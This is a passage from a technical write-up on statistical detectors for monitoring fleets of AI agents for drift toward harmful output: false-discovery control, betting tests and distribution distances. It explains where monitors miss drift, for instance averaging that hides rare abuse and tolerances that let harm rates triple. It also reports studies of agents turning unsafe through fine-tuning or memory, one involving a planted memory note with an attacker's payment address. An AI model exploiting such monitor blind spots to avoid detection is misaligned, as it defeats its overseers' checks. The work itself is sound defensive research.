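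Yao Xie and David Siegmund's mixture statistic is a compromise. It assumes that each agent has changed with probability $p$ and adds up

$$\log\left(1 - p + p\,e^{x_k}\right),$$

where $x_k$ is the evidence from agent $k$ since a candidate change-point. With $p = 0.1$, evidence of 1 contributes only 0.16, and evidence of 5 contributes 2.8. The formula thus mutes the small fluctuations of unchanged agents and lets strong evidence through. In a simulation with 100 streams in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, this statistic was among the fastest when one stream changed and lost its lead as more streams did.

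No single statistic is best for detecting both a shared change and a lone drifting agent, so it makes sense to run a chart of the total alongside the individual detectors. Splitting the allowed false alarms equally between the chart and the set of individual detectors raises each individual threshold by $\log 2$, which delays detection by 26 posts.

### Three ways to count false flags

An operator can't tell from a pooled alarm which agents to pause. A detector that flags individual agents can make several mistakes at once, and statisticians count them in different ways. Let $N$ be the number of agents the detector flags at a given time and $V$ the number of those that have not changed.

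- The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false flag, $P(V \ge 1)$.
- The per-family error rate (PFER) is the expected number of false flags, $\mathbb{E}[V]$.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false flags, $\mathbb{E}[V/\max(N,1)]$, which counts an empty list as free of error.

Suppose the detector flags 20 agents and two of them have not changed. This counts as a complete failure by the first measure, two errors by the second and a false share of 10% by the third. The FDR usually suits an operator who has to read the logs of every flagged agent, because two wasted inspections matter less when the other 18 find a real change. The PFER fits better if a flag shuts down an agent that customers depend on.

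### Why a finite ARL forces an FDR of one

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no detector with a finite ARL can keep its FDR below one at every possible reporting time. If no agent ever changes, the expected time to the first flag is still finite, so a flag is certain to come eventually. An operator who waits for that flag and then reports the flagged agents lists only unchanged agents. The false share is 100% in every such run, so the FDR, which is the average of that share, is one.

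This argument holds for any threshold. Raising the threshold enough to increase the ARL from 10,000 posts to 10 million only delays the false report.

The proof assumes that no agent changes and that the operator reports at the first flag. The first assumption is realistic, since many current agents showed no drift in the experiments, and the second describes the ordinary way to use an alarm. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every case, and a detector with such a guarantee would need an infinite ARL. It doesn't imply that most flags are false when some agents do change.

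### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore allow the error to grow with the time spent monitoring. Their measure, error over patience (EOP), divides the error rate at the reporting time $\tau$ by the expected length of monitoring and takes the worst case:

$$\mathrm{EOP} = \sup_{\text{change-points}}\;\sup_{\tau}\;\frac{\text{error rate at }\tau}{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}.$$

The operator may choose $\tau$ while watching all the data, as long as its expected value is finite. If the EOP is at most $\alpha$ and monitoring lasts at most $B$ observations on average, the error rate is at most $\alpha B$. An operator who accepts an FDR of 0.1 over 10,000 posts per agent, which is 500 rounds, therefore sets

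$$\alpha = \frac{0.1}{10{,}000} = 10^{-5}.$$

This also guarantees that, if nothing changes, the first flag takes at least $1/\alpha = 100{,}000$ posts per agent on average. The bound on the FDR keeps rising after 500 rounds and is no longer informative after 5,000. A monitor that runs indefinitely therefore needs a fresh budget periodically. Restarting the detectors provides one but discards any evidence they have gathered.

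Agents don't all post equally often. Ramdas describes a variant for a single detector that counts observations instead of elapsed time, so the detector uses up its false-alarm allowance only when it receives a score, not while its agent is idle.

### The e-d-BH procedure step by step

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose e-d-BH, which combines e-detectors with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, a widely used method for testing many hypotheses at once. Evaluators of AI systems have started to use related tools. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies the same rule to searches for many behaviours in a model, and *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) treats each of an agent's decisions as a hypothesis to test.

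For $K$ agents, e-d-BH works as follows after each observation:

1. Update one e-detector per agent.
2. Sort the $K$ values from largest to smallest.
3. Compare the value at rank $r$ with $K/(\alpha r)$.
4. Find the largest $r$ whose value reaches its threshold, and flag the top $r$ agents.

With $K = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 10^{-5}$, the threshold at rank $r$ is $10^8/r$. Suppose the five largest values, in units of 10 million, are these:

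| Rank | Evidence | Threshold | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 10.0 | no |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5.0 | yes |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | no |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.5 | yes |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | no |

If no lower rank reaches its threshold either, the procedure flags four agents, although none of them has enough evidence to be flagged alone. Flagging a single changed agent requires evidence of $10^8$, which takes about 689 posts, or 34 rounds. With ten changed agents, each needs $10^7$, which takes about 603 posts, or 30 rounds. The 30-round delay is the same as with a thousandfold ARL, but this procedure also limits the share of false flags.

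The proof that this controls the FDR uses the threshold directly. If the procedure flags $N$ agents, each of them has evidence $M_k \ge K/(\alpha N)$, and so

$$\frac{1}{N} \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\,M_k.$$

Each false flag contributes $1/N$ to the false share. Adding up these contributions gives

$$\frac{V}{N} \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{\text{unchanged } k} M_k.$$

The expected value of an e-detector for an unchanged agent is at most $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, and there are at most $K$ such agents, so the FDR is at most $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$. This bound holds even if the agents are dependent.

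Lower thresholds also make it easier to flag unchanged agents by mistake. When ten changed agents are already flagged, an unchanged agent needs a detector value of only a little over $9 \times 10^6$ to be flagged too. The guaranteed average wait for the first false flag then drops from 100,000 posts to about 9,100. An operator who cannot accept this can use e-d-Bonferroni, which applies the same threshold of $K/\alpha$ to every agent and limits the PFER instead.

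Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni in a simulation with 100 streams of normally distributed data, an error budget of 0.05 over 400 observations and a shift of half a standard deviation. When 50 streams changed, e-d-BH needed 77 observations on average to flag 80% of them, and e-d-Bonferroni needed 112. When ten streams changed, they needed 85 and 104. When nothing changed, each procedure raised a false flag in 3% of runs. Separate detectors with no correction for the number of streams flagged 80% of the changed ones after 61 to 68 observations, but raised a false flag in 97% of the runs without a change. The correction in e-d-BH therefore delayed detection by between 9 and 24 observations, a modest delay given that it makes the list of flagged streams reliable enough for an operator to trust.

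For independent, normally distributed streams, they prove that no procedure can do much better as $\alpha$ goes to zero, because changes in other agents don't show that this one has changed. The number of agents is negligible in this limit, but it matters for the 1,000 posting agents, which add $\log(1{,}000) \approx 6.9$ to a $\log(1/\alpha)$ of 11.5.

### Reports at fixed times and at chosen times

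An operator who reviews the agents on a schedule can use a different guarantee. At a time $t$ fixed in advance, the expected value of an unchanged agent's e-detector is at most $t$. Dividing each e-detector by $t$ and applying the rule with thresholds $K/(qr)$ therefore keeps the FDR at or below $q$ at that time. This is equivalent to comparing the original e-detectors with $Kt/(qr)$. For the posting agents with $q = 0.1$, this threshold stays below the e-d-BH threshold until 10,000 posts.

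The guarantee doesn't cover a report whose timing depends on the data. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested a procedure by Axel Gandy and F. D.-H. Lau that controls the FDR at fixed times. With no change in any of 100 streams, its FDR at times 100, 200 and 400 was about 5%, as intended. But when they reported at the first flag, the FDR was 91%, because the small chance of a false flag at each moment added up across the 400 observations.

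Scheduled reviews don't avoid this entirely, because an empty list counts as error-free in the FDR. An FDR of 10% at each of 500 reviews allows up to 50 reviews, on average, with a list that is entirely false. If nothing drifts, every non-empty list is entirely false.

A third option keeps the ordinary FDR below 0.1 at every reporting time. It replaces the e-detectors with e-processes, which are running measures of evidence. If nothing has changed, an e-process has an expected value of at most one whenever the operator stops. In the betting game, later players start with less money, for example $1/(j(j+1))$ for the player who joins at post $j$, so that all the stakes add up to one. If no agent ever changes, the chance of ever flagging any of the 1,000 agents is then at most 10%.

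These are approximate delays in rounds for a single changed agent and a budget of 0.1:

| Guarantee | Change at post 1 | Post 100 | Post 1,000 | Post 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDR at fixed times | 29 | 29 | 31 | 33 |
| EOP over 10,000 posts | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| FDR at any time (e-processes) | 19 | 34 | 43 | 49 |

E-processes give the strictest guarantee, and they also have the shortest delay when the change is immediate. In the experiments with agents and long conversations, the largest changes often came in the first few rounds, so e-processes deserve more attention for agents than in factories, where a machine may run well for months. For changes after round five, they are slower than e-d-BH, and the gap widens the later the change comes.

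The guarantees of Dandapanthula and Ramdas assume a fixed group of agents and apply to those flagged at the time of the report. They don't cover the case where an operator permanently removes each flagged agent and continues monitoring. Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, allow streams to leave and new ones to join, provided that these decisions don't depend on future scores. Their $K$ is the largest number of streams active at once, so restarting an agent with an empty memory as a new stream doesn't raise the thresholds. Their guarantee holds at fixed times.

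They simulated 100 active streams with a shared source of noise and replaced every flagged stream. The allowed FDR was 10%, but the highest FDR of their basic rule at any time was 1.3%, so rules like this are evidently very cautious. A boosted version had an FDR of 8% and roughly halved the number of missed changes. But its proof requires scores that are independent over time, which agents in a feedback loop don't produce.

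### Agents that share a model, tools or feedback

Agents in one fleet may run on the same model, use the same search tool and react to the same news. The e-d-BH guarantee still holds as long as the expected score of an unchanged agent's next post, given everything that all 1,000 agents have published so far, is at most $\mu_0$. Two agents can post sneering comments about the same story at the same moment without violating this condition.

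The condition fails when one stream reveals another's future. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) illustrates this with a fair coin. A gambler's money grows by half on heads and shrinks by half on tails. After the first toss, a second stream reveals the next toss, and the gambler bets again only if it will be heads. The four equally likely outcomes are 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5 times the stake, which average 1.25 instead of the 1 expected from a fair game.

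Something similar can happen in a fleet if the monitor lines up posts by number instead of by time. A slow agent may write its 300th post on Friday in reply to a fast agent's 350th post from Wednesday. The slow agent's score at step 300 then carries information about a post that the monitor has not yet counted for the fast agent. For e-processes, Wang and colleagues show that such leaks can multiply the FDR by up to $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/K$. With 1,000 agents, this factor is about 7.5, so an FDR of 10% could rise to 75%.

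Ordering posts by time avoids the problem. Where this is impossible, the operator can restore the guarantee by replacing the highest value $x$ that an e-process has reached so far with $\sqrt{x} - 1$. This roughly doubles the delay, because the e-process must reach about $10^8$ for the adjusted value to reach $10^4$. The milder adjustment $0.1\,x^{0.9}$ adds about 40% to the delay.

If agents read each other's posts, one may become abusive and others may copy it. The expected scores of the agents that copy it then rise above $\mu_0$, and a fixed baseline counts them as changed. That seems right, because the harm is real. Lee and colleagues also cover models in which each stream depends on the previous values of all the others, but using them requires knowing this dependence and correcting for it. As with the residuals of a single agent, the correction could hide the harm by treating copied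 abuse as expected.

Mixing models from different companies may not make agents independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same developer or were more accurate. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. All these results concern wrong answers or trading errors, so the correlation between harm scores could be much lower.

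Even a low correlation between agents makes a pooled total much noisier. If any two agents' counts of harmful posts in the same round have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the total rises from 20 to 66. The general increase to 2.5%, which adds 100 harmful posts a round, is then 1.5 standard deviations instead of five, and adding agents hardly helps. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves the corresponding result for financial risk, where a shock to a shared model doesn't average out however large the fleet is. An operator should therefore set the threshold for a pooled total from the observed variation between rounds rather than from a formula for independent posts.

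e-d-BH still controls the average false discovery rate (FDR) when runs are dependent, but the false flags can be concentrated in a few fleets. For example, an FDR of 10% could mean that nine fleets out of ten have no false flags and that every flag in the tenth is false, perhaps hundreds of them. When many agents are flagged in the same round, the operator should first check what they share, such as a new model version, a broken tool or a change in the classifier that produces the scores.

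### Several scores for each agent

An operator may monitor several scores for each agent at once, such as toxicity, deception and unsafe tool use. Five scores for each of 1,000 agents make 5,000 streams. Treating them all as separate raises the threshold fivefold, which adds $\log 5 / 0.0267 = 60$ posts to the delay if the evidence grows at the same rate as before.

The FDR then refers to pairs of agent and score, so it can understate the share of flagged agents that have not changed. Suppose nine changed agents have flags on all five scores, and five unchanged agents have one flag each. Then 10% of the flagged pairs (5 of 50) are false, but 36% of the flagged agents (5 of 14) are unchanged.

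Averaging the five e-detectors of each agent avoids this. The average is valid even though all five scores come from the same posts, so e-d-BH can run on 1,000 streams and limit the share of innocent agents among those flagged. A rise in a single score still has to produce five times the evidence, which again delays detection by 60 posts, but rises in several scores now add up. An operator who worries most about deception can give it half the weight and split the other half equally among the remaining four scores. The extra delay then falls from 60 posts to 26 for deception and rises to 78 for the other scores.

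## Tests that compare later outputs with round zero

Most of the detectors so far track a rate or a mean score. A mean can stay constant while the worst outputs become more frequent. Suppose a judge grades the posting agent's posts on four levels:

| Score | Kind of post | Round zero | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | harmless | 50% | 53% |
| 0.2 | slightly rude | 30% | 30% |
| 0.4 | sneering | 19% | 13% |
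| 0.8 | abusive | 1% | 4% |

The mean score is 0.144 in both columns, so a detector that tracks only the mean cannot detect that abusive posts have become four times as frequent. Tracking the standard deviation as well does not always help. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a normal and a Poisson distribution that both have a mean and a standard deviation of 1. If scores below zero count as unsafe, about a sixth of the outputs are unsafe under the normal distribution and none are under the Poisson.

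Comparing whole distributions is useful when nobody knows in advance which part will change. An operator who already worries about abusive posts can instead count them and run a CUSUM on that count.

### Four measures of distance

Let $p_i$ be the share of posts at level $i$ at round zero and $q_i$ the share later. The KL divergence of the later distribution from round zero is

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

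For the table it is 0.037. A CUSUM built for exactly this change would therefore need about 9.21 / 0.037 = 250 posts, or 12 rounds. The divergence becomes infinite if the later posts include a level that never occurs at round zero. It also depends on the direction: the divergence of round zero from the later distribution is 0.029. *AdaSD* (2025), a paper on faster text generation, prefers the Jensen-Shannon divergence for comparing distributions because it is symmetric and bounded. It measures how far each distribution lies from their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

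$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D(q\,\|\,m).$$

With natural logarithms it ranges from 0 to 0.693. For the table it is 0.0079.

Neither divergence depends on the scores attached to the levels. If abusive posts scored 0.41 instead of 0.8, both divergences would stay the same. The Wasserstein distance takes the scores into account. It is the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other, where work is the share of posts moved times the change in their score. Here 3% of posts move from 0.4 to 0 and another 3% from 0.4 to 0.8, so the distance is 0.03 × 0.4 + 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.024.

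The kernel distance, or maximum mean discrepancy, starts from a kernel $k$, a function that rates how similar two outputs are. If $x$ and $x'$ are outputs from round zero and $y$ and $y'$ are later ones, the squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

The distance grows when outputs resemble others from their own period more than outputs from the other period. *AgentProv* (2026), which compares the tool choices of agents sold by different providers, uses the simplest kernel, which equals 1 for identical outcomes and 0 for all others. With this kernel, the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between the shares: 0.03² + 0.06² + 0.03² = 0.0054. Two thirds of that comes from the decline in sneering. The rise in abuse from 1% to 4% counts no more than the rise in harmless posts from 50% to 53%, so this kernel is a poor choice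 for detecting rare, severe harm.

### Positive distances without any change

Two finite samples from the same agent almost never match exactly, and sampling noise can only push most of these measures up from zero. The table compares the true distances with the average estimates for an unchanged agent, from 100 posts at round zero and 100 later ones:

| Measure | True distance after the change | Average estimate with no change |
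|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.037 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Squared kernel distance | 0.005 | 0.012 |

The KL estimate is infinite on average because in about 23% of such pairs the round-zero sample contains no abusive post and the later sample contains at least one. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) proves that this bias is infinite in general and corrects it by padding the counts of the reference sample. For the kernel distance, *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) describes an estimator that doesn't compare each output with itself. This estimator averages zero when nothing has changed, and individual estimates can be negative.

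Increasing each sample to 1,000 posts reduces the average Jensen-Shannon estimate for an unchanged agent to a tenth of its previous value, but reduces the Wasserstein estimate only to about a third.

To interpret a raw distance, the operator therefore needs to know what distances an unchanged agent would produce. In a test without drift, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) reports an approximate kernel distance of 0.039 with a p-value of 0.70, which means that unchanged data would give a distance at least that large 70% of the time. A permutation test obtains such a p-value by pooling the two samples, shuffling them many times and recomputing the distance after each shuffle.

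The choice of reference round matters as much as the choice of measure. *XDomainBench* (2026) measures drift in the mix of topics as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between one turn and the next. This method hides nearly all of a slow drift because each small step looks like noise, as it does with a moving baseline. If the posting agent's harm rate climbs from 2% to 6% in 20 equal steps, the 20 divergences between neighbouring rounds add up to 0.0003. The divergence between the last round and round zero is 0.0054, about 19 times as large.

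### Betting that two models differ

A permutation test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so an operator who repeats it every round will eventually get one. Richter and colleagues avoid this with a betting test that compares a baseline model $M$ with a current model $M'$. Their test builds on a method by Teodora Pandeva and colleagues.

Each prompt goes to both models, and a scoring function gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, $b$ for the baseline and $b'$ for the current model. A small neural network $\phi$ turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. Training pushes $\phi$ towards high values for scores typical of the baseline and low values for scores typical of the current model. The betting score for a batch of prompts is

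$$S_t = \prod_{i} \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_i) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_i)}{e^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, zero in the strictest version. The index $t-1$ means that the network has learned only from earlier batches, so the bet is fixed before the new scores arrive. The wealth starts at $W_0 = 1$ and multiplies:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,S_t.$$

If the network gives 0.2 to a baseline score and −0.2 to the current one, that prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.4. Nine such prompts in a row bring it above 20.

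If the two models behave alike, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ have the same expected value and each factor averages one. Ville's inequality turns this into a bound on the whole history of the test:

$$P\left(\sup_{t} W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If the model has not changed, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, however often the operator checks. The wealth is an e-process, and *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) cites a result that tests that apply a threshold to an e-process are, in a formal sense, the only admissible ones with such a guarantee. Richter and colleagues also prove that their test eventually detects every difference above the tolerance, provided the network learns well enough.

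The tolerance refers to a distance matched to the network:

$$D(M,M') = \sup_{\phi}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(b) - \phi(b')\bigr].$$

This is the largest average gap any permitted network could find. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, each factor averages at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$, which never exceeds one, so the false-alarm guarantee also covers changes this small.

For a harmful-or-not flag, the distance is always smaller than the change in the harm rate. A rise from 2% to 6% gives a distance of less than 0.04. An operator who sets $\varepsilon = 0.05$ because it seems strict would therefore allow the posting agent's harm rate to more than triple.

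### Toxicity experiments

Richter and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B. They removed the safety training by retraining each model on unsafe answers, saving 10 altered checkpoints per model. They took prompts from a public collection designed to provoke toxic text and scored the answers with the Perspective API.

They ran the test 48 times on each checkpoint, with zero tolerance, $\alpha = 0.05$ and up to 2,000 prompts per run. Even for the checkpoints closest to the original model, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints further from the original.

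The researchers measured false positives by comparing each original model with itself under different random seeds, in 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. The rate stayed below 5% for all three models, which means at most one false alarm per model. With so few runs, the experiment supports the 5% limit less strongly than the theorem does. When they compared altered Llama checkpoints with themselves, nine produced no false alarms and one produced two in 24 runs (8%). If the true rate were 5%, about a third of 24-run tests would produce two or more false alarms.

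They also repeated the classical Kolmogorov-Smirnov test after every batch of 25 prompts. It raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for Llama and Gemma and in none for Mistral. The betting test raised them in 4.2% of runs for Llama and in none for Gemma or Mistral, so the two tests differed by only one or two runs. Repeating a classical test up to 160 times should normally increase false alarms far more. Both samples came from the same prompts, so they were probably more alike than the test assumes, which would have kept its false alarms down.

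For the tests with tolerance, Richter and colleagues retrained Llama on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as translation and turning code into text. Toxicity rose in all five versions. The most toxic version, trained partly on detecting stereotypes, surpassed even a model deliberately tuned to refuse less. The smallest tolerance was 0.0038, the distance between Llama and the same model with different sampling settings. At low tolerances, the test flagged all five versions in all 24 runs. Detection fell as the tolerance approached each version's estimated distance, and at high tolerances the test flagged none.

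For one version, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% at two tolerance values, with three false alarms in 24 runs at each value. If the true rate were 5%, three or more false alarms would occur about 12% of the time, so chance is a plausible explanation. Another is that the estimated distance was too low. In a separate check, estimated distances kept rising as the network received more data, up to the full set of prompts. A tolerance therefore depends on the network and the amount of data used to produce it, so an operator cannot copy one from another study.

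The test's result can depend heavily on how the tolerance is set. In a translation experiment, Richter and colleagues set it to the change caused by adding examples to Llama's prompt. For the 8B model, the tolerance was 0.0072, and the test distinguished Llama from a better translator, Aya 23 8B, in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. The examples had a larger effect on the 70B model, so its tolerance was 0.0604. With that tolerance, the test did not detect a difference between the 70B model and Aya 23 35B in 600 prompts, although Aya's average translation score was about 55% higher.

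### The same agent with and without its history

In all these experiments the weights, the sampling settings or the model itself differed. Richter and colleagues did not test agents that change through feedback, but their method extends to them naturally. The baseline is the agent with an empty memory, and the current model is the same agent with the history it has accumulated:

1. After a feedback round, copy the agent's context and memory and make the copy read-only, so that test prompts leave no trace.
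2. Give each test prompt to the agent once with this copy and once with an empty memory, keeping the weights, tools and sampling settings the same.
3. Score both outputs and update the wealth.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

If the history has no effect on the scores, both outputs have the same score distribution for every prompt. The proof by Richter and colleagues assumes that past wealth and the next betting score are independent, which isn't quite true when the network learns from past scores. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) gives a weaker sufficient condition, which is that the expected value of each factor, given everything observed so far, is at most one. The paired test satisfies this condition even though feedback makes the agent's rounds dependent, because both outputs are generated afresh after the history is fixed.

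For a jump from 2% to 6%, the best possible bet increases the logarithm of the wealth by 0.0108 per pair, so the wealth reaches 20 after about log 20 / 0.0108 = 280 pairs. A test given the exact 2% rate would need about 110 outputs. The learning network starts without a good bet, so it would need more than 280 pairs. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) proves a lower bound of the same form for a related betting test.

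Like the extra round-zero posts, these test outputs don't have to be published. With 300 pairs after every round, a tripled harm rate could trigger an alarm within a round or two, which isn't possible with a detector that relies on 20 published posts a round. The comparison also holds the task fixed, so a change in the news or in customers' questions isn't mistaken for drift. But if the provider updates the underlying model, both versions of the agent change together and the test may miss the change, so the operator also needs to keep scores from the original round zero.

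Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, used nearly this design, but without a betting test. An early trial showed why the design was necessary. In it, an email agent worked through 1,867 messages from an Enron mailbox, dated January 2000 to August 2001. Cumulative violations rose both for the agent with memory and for one without, because the messages themselves became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

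They then built memories from ever longer stretches of ordinary office work and tested each with the same 40 prompts. In two synthetic offices, the share of prompts with a violation caused by memory rose to between 30% and 50% for memory designs that search widely through the past, but stayed mostly between 10% and 20% for a design that favours recent items. These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use because the prompts were chosen for having caused trouble in a pilot run. For agents with file-based memory, violations also rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. *MemEvoBench* (2026) likewise found far fewer unsafe answers when it removed a memory shaped by earlier rounds.

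Al-Tawaha and colleagues counted a pair only if the output with memory was unsafe and the one without was safe. This count can be positive even when memory has no effect. If each version were independently unsafe 20% of the time, 16% of pairs would be counted. They reduced this problem by also requiring that the unsafe content be traceable to the memory. The betting test instead addresses it by reducing the wealth when a pair has the opposite result.

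After an alarm, the same kind of comparison can identify the memory entry responsible. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restarts an agent from a saved state, neutralizes one retrieved entry and compares what follows with the original run. In its airline-booking example, a routine-looking note contained an attacker's payment address, while a note that looked more unusual was harmless. Each retrieved entry requires its own replay of the remaining task, so *DriftGuard* uses replays only to train a faster model that estimates each entry's risk during normal operation. An operator investigating a single alarm can run the replays directly.

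### Tests on the text itself

Some tests need no harm score because they compare embeddings of the outputs. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

In *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bridgeford and Helm (2025) built 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. All used the same small model, but each answered with the help of its own politician's tweets up to a given date. At 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, every agent was given 100 questions each on public health, politics and sweets, and answered each question 25 times.

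The test averages the embeddings of the 25 answers for each agent, date and question. It then places all agents and dates on a low-dimensional map, where distances approximate the differences between the averages. The test statistic is the distance an agent moves on the map between two dates. To find out how far an unchanged agent would appear to move, the test shuffles the agent's answers between the dates and places it on the map again.

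On public health, the largest movements clustered around the first two years of COVID-19 (rank correlation 0.51, p = 0.014). The pattern was weaker and not significant on politics, and absent on sweets. The control questions make it more plausible that the test detected a real change of opinion, although agents also moved somewhat on sweets.

In simulations, the test raised false alarms for 5% to 10% of unchanged agents, against a nominal rate of 5%. With 99 agents, that means five to ten false alarms at every comparison. A version that used separate answers for building the map and for testing had a false-alarm rate close to 5%, with slightly less power. Bridgeford and Helm also tested whole groups of agents by randomly swapping each agent's two dates, which took much less computation and mostly kept the false-alarm rate near 5%.

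Averaging the answers makes rare side effects hard to detect. If abusive answers to a question rise from 1% to 4%, the average embedding moves by only 3% of the distance between an abusive answer and an ordinary one. A mean score has much the same weakness. The test also assumes independent answers to isolated questions, so testing an agent in the middle of a feedback loop would require the read-only copy described above. Helm and colleagues warn that the test will flag any natural drift, because it compares only two dates.

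Other detectors compare the full distribution of embeddings. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) applies the kernel distance to recent and reference embeddings, using a kernel in which similarity decreases smoothly with distance. *ASK-NN* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour test. Such tests assume that if two samples differ, a text's nearest neighbours tend to come from its own sample.

The best method depends on the kind of change. Yang compared measures of the shape of the embedding cloud with standard measures in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*. When the cloud was rearranged around the same centre, the best shape measure reached an AUC of 0.858, while the kernel distance, a standard measure, reached 0.782. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a changed sample above an unchanged one. Standard measures did better when the mix of subtopics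 changed, and all methods were only moderately good at detecting a change of style. Yang studied texts that users send to models, so the results may not apply to what agents write.

### A change in which direction?

A divergence does not depend on which outputs are harmful. If the posting agent's abusive posts fell from 4% to 1% instead of rising from 1% to 4%, the Jensen-Shannon divergence would still be 0.0079, and the Wasserstein and kernel distances would also be unchanged. The test by Richter and colleagues flagged Aya for translating better than Llama. The problem is worse with embeddings, because a new topic or a shorter style also shifts them. Bridgeford and Helm leave it to future work to separate such harmless drift from drift towards unsafe behaviour.

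Dongre and colleagues call KL divergence from GPT-4.1 a proxy, and in their simulated customer conversations, models with lower divergence did not always score higher for quality. Qwen 2 7B and Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same average divergence, 6.82 and 6.88, but a judging model gave them 2.86 and 2.69 points out of 5. Llama 3.1 8B had a clearly lower divergence, 5.83, but scored 2.84, slightly below Qwen. Divergence and quality did move together when the models were reminded of the goal: the reminders reduced the divergence of all three by 6% to 12% and raised their judge scores by 16% to 27%.

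One remedy is to bet only on an increase in harm. With the same pairs of outputs from the agent with and without its history, the factor becomes

$$1 + \lambda\,\bigl(g(b') - g(b)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and $g$ is any function from 0 to 1 that rises with the harm score. If the history leaves the average of $g$ unchanged or lowers it, the factor averages at most one and Ville's inequality applies. An agent that becomes more polite then has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering an alarm. To catch the growing tail in the first table, the operator can set $g$ to 1 for abusive posts and 0 for all others. With the best $\lambda$, the rise from 1% to 4% takes about 300 pairs to detect. Richter and colleagues did not test this variant either. If the operator doesn't know where harm will appear, several functions $g$ can run side by side, with their wealth averaged as in a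 mixture of e-detectors.

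## Experiments with detectors on conversations and agent runs

No published experiment appears to run a CUSUM on toxicity or deception scores across an agent's feedback rounds. The closest work concerns attacks by users. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran a CUSUM on risk scores computed from a model's internal activations at each turn of a conversation. Combined with a component that simulated the next few turns, the CUSUM raised alarms on average about one turn before the model complied with the attack. Other experiments track correct answers, unsafe replies, data leaks or invented facts. They are indirect evidence about side effects, but they test detectors on short, noisy streams of real model output.

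### An accuracy collapse without a warning

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three models keep records over dialogues of 100 turns. At each turn the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked one question about the current state. A program computed the right answer, so accuracy was known exactly at every turn. Each model went through 30 dialogues in two versions. In one, it saw the full transcript, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it saw only the new message and a correct summary of the state so far. These are the shares of correct answers, in per cent:

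| Model | Transcript, turns 1–5 | Transcript, turns 6–20 | Transcript, turns 21–100 | Summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 61 | 25 | 9 | 65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 60 | 31 | 11 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61 | 31 | 8 | 71 |

With the transcript, accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within roughly twenty turns. Harder questions don't explain the fall, because in dialogues whose questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy over turns 21–100 was still 10% to 14% with the transcript, compared with 82% to 86% with the summary. The cause is less clear, because the summary shortens the context, removes earlier mistakes and supplies the correct state at the same time. Newer models may also stay accurate for longer. Gemma 4 31B was left out because it scored too high even on the hardest questions.

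The study measured accuracy and reasoning quality, not toxicity or deception, so it is better evidence about detectors than about how side effects grow.

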